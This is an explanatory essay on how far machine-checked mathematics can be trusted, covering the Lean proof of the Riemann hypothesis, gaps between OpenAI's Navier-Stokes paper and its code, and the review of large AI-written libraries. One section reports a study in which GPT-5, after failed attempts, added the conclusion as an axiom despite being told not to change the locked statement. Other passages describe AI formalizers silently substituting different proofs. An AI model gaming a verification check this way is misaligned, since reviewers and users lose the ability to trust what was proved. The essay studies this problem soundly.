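- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half. For natural numbers, Lean would round 1/2 down to 0, but `s.re` is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division here.

More than two years before the proof, a contributor added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib "just for fun", in *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports a slip in the first version, concerning s = 1. In an old version of Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function*, the author admits not having checked what value Lean assigns to zeta there. The value was not 0, so the slip did no harm, but it shows that experts can overlook something even in a single line.

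Gomes and Kontorovich word the hypothesis differently in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*. They consider only numbers s with a real part strictly between 0 and 1, and their hypothesis is that if η(s) = 0, the real part of s is 1/2. Here η is the Dirichlet eta function. MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis* gives its relation to zeta as η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s). The factor in brackets is never 0 in that strip, so the two functions have the same zeros there. The strip contains neither 1 nor any trivial zero, so this version doesn't need Mathlib's two exclusions. It is equivalent to Mathlib's version because mathematicians proved long ago that zeta has only trivial zeros outside the strip.

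### Whether Mathlib's zeta is Riemann's

The line is only as good as the definition behind `riemannZeta`. If the real part of s is greater than 1, mathematicians define zeta by a series:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Elsewhere the series has no finite sum, and Riemann's zeta function extends it smoothly to every complex number except 1. Mathlib instead defines the function as a special case of a more general family, the Hurwitz zeta functions, so a reader who looks up the definition won't see the series.

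Two theorems in Mathlib make up for this. They show that `riemannZeta` equals the series wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Two functions that are differentiable everywhere except at 1 and agree on that region must agree everywhere except perhaps at 1, by a standard result of complex analysis. `riemannZeta` is therefore the right function everywhere except perhaps at 1, which the statement excludes. Readers don't need to study Mathlib's construction to rely on this argument, just as the uniqueness theorem for the real numbers lets them ignore how Mathlib builds those.

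Readers still have to interpret the theorem about the series correctly. One version in Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* adds up 1/n^s over all natural numbers, including 0. The extra term, 1/0^s, is 0 only because of Lean's conventions about powers of 0 and division by 0. The page also includes a version that adds up 1/(n + 1)^s, for people who would rather not rely on those conventions.

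Mathlib also contains many familiar facts about zeta, which serve as probes of the definition. Among those that Loeffler and Stoll describe are:

- the Euler product, which writes ζ(s) as a product with one factor 1/(1 − p^(−s)) for each prime p, and is the reason the function has anything to do with primes
- the functional equation, which relates ζ(1 − s) to ζ(s)
- the value at 2, which is Leonhard Euler's famous sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

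The uniqueness argument makes these facts logically unnecessary, but a mistake in the series theorem would probably have made one of them impossible to prove.

A careless definition of the zeta function could have made the formal statement false, as the extended Riemann hypothesis shows. This hypothesis makes the same claim about Dedekind zeta functions, one for each of the number systems called number fields. Google DeepMind deliberately leaves it out of its collection of formal conjectures because Mathlib defines Dedekind zeta functions only by their series. Where the series has no sum, Lean assigns the value 0, so the function would appear to have zeros whose real part isn't 1/2, such as one at s = 0.7. The wording that works for `riemannZeta` would therefore be provably false for Dedekind zeta functions.

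### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a blog post called "And the proof is checked in Lean". As Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarizes it, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any such proof:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
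3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified on November 21 that Alpöge's proof passes on all four. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certificate.

Computers can answer the last three questions. Dozens of people compiled the 175,187 files and obtained the same export file, a plain record of the proof that runs no code of its own. To find out whether the code proves the right statement, volunteers wrote a short file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, con-leche and the Comparator tool described earlier, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. Alpöge's library therefore can't have changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` or any other symbol in the statement.

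The volunteers wrote their challenge file after the proof existed, which is normally a weakness. Comparator's instructions, copied at Ecosyste.ms, assume that nobody has already compiled the submitted proof on the same machine, since malicious code in it could alter the challenge file. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one user argues that a challenge file written afterwards is still useful because it gives people an easily inspected version of the statement. The late date mattered even less for the Riemann hypothesis, because the file only had to refer to a line that Mathlib's contributors had published years before anyone had a proof, so the line could not have been written to fit one.

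People ran several more checkers to guard against flaws in Lean, because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July had got past two kernels. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded in a public log of such tests that con-leche accepted the whole proof in about three minutes and nanoda in about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Lean4lean initially stopped at five files because they exceeded a limit on the number of steps, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The log was not quite complete by November 22. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that Sutherland was still having the official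 kernel recheck the complete export, although the communities' certificate already lists that kernel among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

As evidence that the statement is right, the communities say that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it carefully, but they don't name the experts or describe the vetting, so on its own this is an appeal to authority. The theorems about `riemannZeta` make the case much stronger, because anybody who knows complex analysis can follow the argument from them. So does the statement's history, since it was public for years and Loeffler and Stoll described it in a journal article in 2025. Sankei Shimbun's *167年の難問「リーマン予想」、40日で「証明」 コンピューターに人間の理解追い付かず* also considers the risk of a wrong translation small, because many researchers had already worked on the translation together.

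### Equivalent forms and generalizations

Sutherland added a test of the statement itself. He checked whether the proof also yields other claims that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, HeadTopics reports. Some of these are much more elementary. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n ≥ 1 satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ),

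where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3.

Lagarias's inequality does not involve complex numbers or the zeta function, so formalizing it takes far fewer definitions that could be wrong. Deriving a claim like this from `RiemannHypothesis` would be good evidence that the formal statement has the consequences it should. But the derivation has to actually use the statement, because any two proved theorems trivially imply each other.

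Alpöge's library also proves generalizations of the hypothesis, and Sutherland compared five theorems in all with their intended statements. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The other theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta in which a repeating pattern of coefficients, called a character, replaces the 1s in the numerators of the fractions. Their statements are easier to get wrong. Google DeepMind and Alpöge word the generalization differently, and both wordings are sensible. Google DeepMind's version states that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and covers only primitive characters, meaning those that don't come from a shorter pattern. It also has to list the trivial zeros separately for different kinds of character. Extending it to all characters would make it false, because some of the additional functions have extra zeros with real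 part 0. Alpöge's theorem covers all characters, as MathWorld explains, but states only that no zeros have real part greater than 1/2.

Once people have settled on a statement, they can reuse it. On November 25, Sernau and collaborators released a 76,149-line rewrite of the proof, less than 0.5% of the original length. Sutherland checked it against the same five statements, so nobody had to consider again what the Riemann hypothesis means.

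### The forced Navier-Stokes problem

The right statement to prove was less obvious for the Navier-Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its official description allows a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that smooth solutions exist for all time if no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two are that solutions can break down, and these allow a smooth outside force. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's AI agents resolved a version with an outside force. A correct proof of breakdown under a force would still leave open whether solutions can break down without one, which many people would consider the natural question.

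Lean can't determine which question people meant to ask. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question, although nobody in the article disputes its logic. De Moura says there that community members ran the proof, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed.

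Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, but conclude that it doesn't show that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct. They use two simple exercises to explain how code can verify a theorem without verifying the written argument for it.

### How a wrong argument yields a correct Lean proof

The first exercise is to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof claiming that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), from which the result follows. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof. It instead produced a proof using the correct factorization, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had compiled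 might conclude that the original argument was sound.

In the other exercise the written proof is correct. The claim is that if A is a real symmetric matrix, a square grid of numbers with aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, the trace of A² (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal) is at least 0. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The trace of A² is then the sum of the squares of the diagonal entries. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and observes that

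tr(A²) = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0.

This is a shorter proof and arguably a better one, but it doesn't check the argument that the user supplied.

This happens because the AI revises its Lean proof only until Lean accepts it as a proof of the given theorem, and nothing in that procedure compares the reasoning with the original. If the original contains an error that can't be repaired, the AI can succeed only by finding another proof. This is the silent correction that Cornish and colleagues measured in single steps, but here it replaces the whole argument. The correction is useful to people who want to know whether the theorem is true, but it misleads a referee.

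Bastounis and colleagues add that translating the finished Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the referee's problem, because somebody would still have to compare its reasoning with the original.

### Where OpenAI's paper and code differ

The first mismatch is in a lemma about undoing a derivative. F is a smooth function of two periodic variables with average value 0, and N takes the derivative of a function in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). N⁻¹F is the function with average 0 whose derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. The two versions are:

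- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker. If F has moderate derivatives up to order m + 4 and a very large one of order m + 5, only the paper's version gives a useful bound.

The extra derivative comes from the method of proof. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Undoing the derivative means dividing each wave by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |k|), which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. The paper uses four more derivatives of F than the result needs. One compensates for the division, and the other three leave terms of size (1 + |k|)^(−3). The Lean proof needs a fifth because it relies on an auxiliary theorem that requires terms of size (1 + |k|)^(−4).

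A reader can confirm the paper's version by hand. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from 0 grows in proportion to r, so the terms add up to roughly the sum over r of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. Given the paper's bound on the division, four extra derivatives are enough. Nothing here suggests that the lemma is wrong, but its support comes from this short calculation rather than from Lean.

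The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the equations must have the same velocity. A proof of breakdown needs such a result, because otherwise a different solution with the same starting conditions might stay smooth. Let w be the difference between the two velocities and R the radius of a large ball. B measures the size of w near the ball, and A measures the size of its derivatives there. One step bounds a quantity that involves the difference in pressure:

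- Paper: (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The final terms are the same, since 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). The bounds otherwise differ, and only the Lean bound depends on A. The paper has an inequality between A and B, but its direction is wrong for removing A from the Lean bound. However, the Lean result holds at every moment in the period considered, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

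The arguments also differ in how they handle the pressure. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses only a special case that is easy to prove, along with an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative, and this inequality is the source of A. A Lean proof can't simply cite a theorem that nobody has formalized, so the AI may have used the argument that required less new work.

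### How much the mismatches show

OpenAI's reply suggests that its models produced two distinct proofs. That would explain both mismatches, and "mistranslation" would be a harsh word for code that nobody translated from the paper. But it would also mean that Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument, which is what matters to the paper's readers. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers. This is true of the main theorem, but readers could easily think the description also covers the numbered lemmas. Anyone who used the paper's bound with m + 4 in other work would be relying on an estimate that the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish.

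Bastounis and colleagues also limit their claim. They take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and ask only that it receive the same peer review as any other. They give only two detailed examples because comparing the texts by hand is slow and delicate. GPT-6 Astra Ultra found each discrepancy in just over three minutes, but its agreement isn't independent evidence, since the researchers told it which passage they suspected. Its answers are useful mainly because they point to particular lines of code that a person can check. After a preliminary look, the researchers also predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but they give no example.

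People can use Lean to find errors in a written argument if they formalize its intermediate claims themselves. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo proposing a proof of another generalization of the Riemann hypothesis. MathWorld reports that a group of contributors documented gaps in the draft, along with Lean-checked counterexamples to some of its intermediate statements. An AI searching for any proof of the final theorem would not have needed to report those errors. But a counterexample reveals an error in the draft only if the formal statement it refutes has the same meaning as the draft's. Few people had read those statements before, and Mathlib had no ready-made versions of them, so the contributors had to judge each translation themselves.

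## Whether trust in statements can keep pace with machine-written mathematics

Contributors could judge those translations by hand because they were examining a single draft. In October and November 2026, AI companies released Lean proofs of thousands of statements, faster than people could compare the statements with the mathematics they were meant to express. How much this matters depends on how much of a machine-written proof people have to read.

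### Reading the statement and skipping the proof

Optimists answer that people have to read very little:

1. If a sound kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is.
2. What the statement means depends only on its own text and on the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions.
3. Someone who has read the statement and those definitions therefore knows what the proof establishes, and can ignore the rest of the code.

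The rest includes every lemma and every construction that appears only in the proof. Some definitions contain proofs, such as a proof that a subgroup is normal, but readers can skip those too, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

Fermat's Last Theorem suits this argument because a reader needs to know only what whole numbers, addition and powers are to understand it. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof in about 13 million lines of Lean, written in 11 days. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement. People therefore had to judge only that one-line statement, which they had already done long before the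 proof was written.

Developers have begun to organize their work so that people can check the statements without reading the proofs. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a file that lists twelve main results, the Lean name of each and the axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. On lean-eval, a public leaderboard on Lean's website, reviewers examine the statement of each new problem before accepting it, and comparator then checks the solutions automatically.

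The argument is sound, but the reading in step 3 can be a lot of work. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin defined a perfectoid space in Lean, an object that Peter Scholze had introduced a few years earlier. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that they had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions, with 30,000 connections between them. A theorem about perfectoid spaces may take one line to state, but nobody will read 3,000 definitions before believing it, so readers rely on other people having checked most of them.

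OpenAI's file of twelve results also has a field for review status, which is set to "agent-reviewed". This means that AI agents had looked at the translations, and noze infers that peer review had not begun. People still have to read the statements, though the file makes them easy to find.

### How well people read formal statements

People may also misjudge a formal statement they have read. In 2023 Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the common belief that people find formal specifications easy to interpret. They showed 62 people sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about how quantities change over time. Participants had to determine whether a robot that obeyed the rules would avoid harm and complete its task. Some saw the raw formulas, some a version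 closer to English and some a decision tree.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve whatever they saw, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Those who already knew formal methods did somewhat better than the others, but they were overconfident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

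A number theorist reading a line of Lean about primes has an easier task than someone checking a robot's rules, which can interact in ways the reader has to work out move by move. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, who judged translations of university mathematics, agreed with each other far more often than these figures suggest. The habit of approving is more worrying, because if 95 of every 100 machine-written statements are faithful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95% of the time but catch none of the errors.

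### The Stacks Project in 16 million lines

The Stacks Project is an open-source reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that equations define. Johan de Jong of Columbia University began it in 2005, and it now runs to about 7,500 pages. On November 4, 2026, the AI company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the whole work. Coordinated groups of AI agents wrote its roughly 16 million lines. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* contrasts the new release with the company's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, released eight days earlier. The classification is a single famous theorem, whereas the Stacks Project is a collection of definitions and lemmas that others can import into their proofs.

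A library like that has no final statement that people can read on its own. Any lemma may become a step in somebody's argument, so each one has to match the meaning of the text. Skipping the proofs still saves most of the reading, but it leaves thousands of statements to check.

Axiom Math's website *Stacks Project in Lean* describes a library with two parts. A person has compared everything in `StacksCore` with the original text and brought it up to Mathlib's standards. `StacksFrontier` contains code by AI agents that nobody has reviewed in this way yet. Lean checks every proof in both. Each definition and theorem of the Stacks Project has a permanent four-character tag, and the Lean versions have the same tags, so a reader can compare the two. Before volunteers formalize something new, they must submit a plan with the exact informal statement and the Lean statement they intend to prove,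 and one of four named maintainers must approve it.

These are good rules, and the labels accurately show what people have and haven't read. The difficulty is the amount of reading. If comparing one page of the Stacks Project with its Lean version takes an hour, each of the four maintainers would need 1,875 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A year is reasonable for a reference work that geometers will use for decades. But at the pace of Axiom's two autumn releases, the AI agents would have produced dozens of other libraries by then.

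### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an internal model. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository as cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 verified manuscripts, or 22% of the 722. The figures may well be compatible, because several manuscripts can concern the same problem, and 162 is about 44% of 372.

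The ordinary worry about the results without a Lean proof is that their arguments are wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expected errors, possibly serious, among those that Lean had not checked.

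For the results with a Lean proof, the question is whether the Lean statement and the manuscript make the same claim. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises more formalizations and better exposition but does not explain how anyone compared the statements. Ten days later, seven prominent members of the Lean community complained in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that many of the pairs "diverge in subtle or significant ways". They give no count or examples, so readers can't tell how many of these differences affect a main theorem and how many affect only intermediate steps, as in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper.

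If 42% of 372 problems have a Lean proof, there are about 156 main results to compare. The mathematicians who know these problems could read the statements in a few weeks, and OpenAI could have asked them to do so before publication. The mismatches in this release therefore seem to result more from publishing before this check than from a limit on how much people can read.

Finding the right reader for each result is an obstacle, though. Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At the Royal Society later that month, he said that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports.

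### What small error rates add up to

Two invented examples illustrate how errors accumulate. In the first, AI systems write 100,000 formal statements, of which 5% are unfaithful. A filter performs as well as Mohammad and Sheikh's provability fingerprinting, catching 89.6% of unfaithful statements and wrongly flagging 3.0% of faithful ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 4,480 | 520 | 5,000 |
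| Faithful | 2,850 | 92,150 | 95,000 |
| Total | 7,330 | 92,670 | 100,000 |

People now have to read 7,330 statements instead of 100,000. At a quarter of an hour each, that takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The filter misses 520 unfaithful statements, or about 1 in 178 of those it passes. That error rate may be acceptable for someone who uses one theorem and reads its statement first, but it is less acceptable if an AI agent builds new proofs from the library and looks up hundreds of statements without anyone reading them.

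The second example concerns definitions. Suppose a theorem rests on 200 definitions, each of which is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Even if each definition has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is almost a one in five chance that at least one definition the theorem depends on is wrong. With 3,000 definitions, as for perfectoid spaces, that chance rises to about 95%.

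The real situation is probably better than the second example suggests, because an error in a definition doesn't always affect the theorems that use it. The strange value of Mathlib's zeta function at 1 makes no difference to the Riemann hypothesis. And a definition that mathematicians have used in hundreds of proofs is surely more than 99.9% reliable. But the example still shows that checking the text of a theorem isn't enough when an AI system has also just written the definitions.

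### When a model writes both the statement and the proof

An AI system that controls both the statement and the proof can avoid a hard problem by changing the statement. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (April 2026), Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut looked for this behavior in two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 303 logic problems in plain English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. For each problem, the model has to write the premises in Lean as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation, or report that it can do neither. No library constrains the translation, so a model could add the conclusion to the axioms, and Lean would accept the resulting proof.

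In the first part of the experiment, the models wrote everything in a single pass. In some runs they chose which answer to prove. In others the researchers assigned the answer, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. They ran every condition three times. Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the code, depending on the model and condition, and the models usually reported failure when they couldn't find an honest proof. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating.

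Kim and colleagues found 124 accepted proofs of wrong answers and had Claude Opus 4.5 classify them. It judged the formalization faithful in 95. The hint seems to have had some effect, since the unfaithful share was 35% with it and 16% without. The figure of 95 is odd, because a valid proof from faithfully translated premises can't reach a wrong answer unless the problem is faulty or ambiguous. Kim and colleagues identified eight faulty FOLIO problems, including some with the contradictory premises that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Where the problem is neither faulty nor ambiguous, Claude must have overlooked errors in the translation.

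In the second part, the model did the two tasks separately. It first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with "sorry" as a placeholder for the proof. The researchers then told it to fill in the proof without changing anything else. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked text, but some of its translations were wrong from the start.

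In one problem that shows the difference, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs an unstated rule that whoever wins the most medals in an event's host city wins the most at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to derive the conclusion and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

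Comparator would catch what GPT-5 did, because the final axioms differ from those in the first file. It would not flag DeepSeek-R1's version, and neither did the AI judge. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed six errors and flagged some harmless rewordings. Both models are old and the problems are short puzzles, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems that work with Mathlib. The experiment still shows a risk in relying on a challenge file written by the same AI system that writes the proof, because locking a statement keeps it from changing but doesn't make it faithful to the informal claim.

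### Sharing definitions

If a thousand theorems use the same 200 definitions, people can check those 200 carefully instead of checking 200,000 separate ones. This is the main reason for building on Mathlib. According to a slide in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research, so the job would be rather small.

The remedy works only if mathematicians agree on what the definitions should be and somebody has time to review them, which isn't always the case. One group recently formalized a quantum field theory in Lean, using five axioms from a well-known book. The blog post *Formalization of QFT?* objects that physicists and mathematicians have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, and that the definition used here doesn't fit the theories that matter in fundamental physics. As for time, *Accelerating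 mathematics* reports that more than 2,000 contributions are waiting for expert review at Mathlib. A reviewer of advanced definitions has to know both the subject and Lean, and technology companies hire many of the people who do.

Sharing definitions also means that one error can affect every theorem. If each of a thousand theorems had its own set of 200 definitions, as in the example above, about 181 theorems would rest on at least one wrong definition. If they all share one set, there is an 82% chance that no theorem is affected and an 18% chance that all thousand are. The expected number of affected theorems is the same in both cases. Sharing helps only because people then have time to check each definition more thoroughly. If that raises the reliability of each from 0.999 to 0.9999, the probability that all 200 are right rises from 82% to 98%.

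### Comparing independent formalizations

Two teams, or two AI systems, could formalize the same claim separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If each produces an unfaithful version 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both versions will be unfaithful only 0.25% of the time. Even then, the two versions will usually be wrong in different ways, and the attempt to prove them equivalent may reveal this. As before, a proof that two theorems are equivalent has to derive each from the other rather than prove each on its own.

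The medal problem shows that translators' errors may not be independent. The English premise mentions only Tokyo, and its wording makes it easy to equate Tokyo with the Olympics. The textbook version of the extreme value theorem also omits a detail, "nonempty", so two translators who follow the text closely will both omit it. Suppose half of all errors come from the source text and every translator makes them. Then 2.5% of the pairs will be unfaithful and agree with each other. That is 2,500 statements in 100,000, ten times as many as if the errors were independent.

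Comparing translations can still expose a misleading text if the translators are inconsistent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about some person in one run and about everyone in another. Anyone who saw both versions would know to look at the sentence again. Statements that people can examine before any proof exists would help. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, mentions the Annals Challenge, a project that aims to state the theorems of the journal *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them.

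### AI reviewers and random audits

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every statement. But in a presentation on ATLAS, a system that has formalized 26 textbooks, Meta (2026) lists the use of language models to judge faithfulness as a limitation, and plans to work with Lean experts on better checks. Using several reviewers may catch errors that one misses. If a second reviewer caught 89.6% of the 520 errors that the first one missed, only 54 would remain. This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch those errors as any others. If both reviewers have the same weakness, all 520 remain, and the second approval gives people false confidence.

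Different models are likely to fail in the same way when the information they need is missing. When researchers removed the context from the FaithAlign items, GPT-6 Astra usually failed to notice that the text allowed more than one verdict, and a second model reading the same text would have no more information. Adding another reviewer of the same kind helps less than adding a different kind of evidence, such as the rest of the textbook or a Lean proof that a definition has an expected property.

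A random audit estimates the error rate without finding every error. If 1% of the statements in a library were unfaithful, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. An audit of 300 statements that finds no errors is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A rate below 1% could still mean hundreds of errors in a library of 100,000 statements, but users of `StacksFrontier` would learn far more from such an audit than from the fact that the code compiles.

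Audits rely on auditors recognizing errors when they see them. If auditors miss half of the errors at random, the same clean result supports a limit of only about 2%. If they always miss a certain kind of error, for instance because they read each statement but not its definitions, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Clustered errors also weaken an audit that samples by chapter. Reading thirty statements in each of ten chapters still makes 300, but if one faulty definition spoils a whole chapter, the audit has in effect tested only ten cases.

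### Finding errors through use

Mathematicians have always found many mistakes by trying to use each other's results. In February 2022, on the day OpenAI published some problems that its system had solved in Lean, a reader noticed that a line in one of them described a function f instead of g. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI agreed on the Lean community's forum that the mistake made the problem much easier, although the proof was valid for the statement as written. He said that this is what happens when many people look at one's work.

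This remedy works only if people use the statement and notice when it doesn't do what they expect. Avigad and colleagues doubt that much machine-written code will have such users. When a company used AI to complete a project on sphere packing, the original team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again. Avigad and colleagues also expect the 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value. Nobody needs to use that code to be sure the theorem is stated correctly, but the same isn't true of an obscure lemma in a large library.

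AI agents may be the heaviest users of these libraries, and they may not notice or report what a person would. A misformalized theorem with a valid proof is true, so using it never leads to a contradiction. Usually, users find instead that it is too weak. An agent can then prove the version it needs and leave the faulty one in place for the next user. If agents misunderstand a definition in the same way its author did, they can build a large and consistent theory of the wrong concept. The error is then discovered only when somebody looks for a familiar example and finds that the theory doesn't include it.

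### Who answers for a machine-checked theorem

Even if people could detect every misformalization, some mathematicians would object to relying on proofs that nobody has read. The Association for Human Mathematics argues in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for Alpöge's Lean code, or even to understand it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. In its view, AI companies are promoting technical validity at the expense of clarity and understanding, and their way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work.

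On certainty, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes a good case that a computer's verdict is the best confirmation available, because the code is too long for anybody to read. Although the article concedes that having one computer check another's work sounds circular, a proof checker follows fixed logical rules and works quite differently from a language model. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The false Collatz disproof needed a separate bug in each of two kernels. Human refereeing doesn't provide full certainty either. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had a gap that took a year to repair. The "trust bottleneck" that the Simons Foundation describes affects human proofs too.

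They have no such answer to the complaint about understanding, and many of them share it. Avigad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting Lean, accuse OpenAI of "a remarkable disregard for readers". In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier-Stokes proof. Mathematicians want proofs partly for their methods, which a kernel check doesn't provide. But judging whether a statement is faithful requires understanding the claim, not the proof, and number theorists understood the Riemann hypothesis long before anybody had proved it.

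The objection about responsibility is strongest where nobody has read the statements. People can vouch for the line that states what the code proves, even if the code runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities did so when they certified the Riemann hypothesis, and Axiom names the people who review `StacksCore`. OpenAI has gone further with a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until they are convinced it is correct. Mathematicians have criticized the secrecy, but at least somebody will answer for the result. If only AI agents have reviewed a statement, and it turns out not to match its title, no person can explain why they thought it did.
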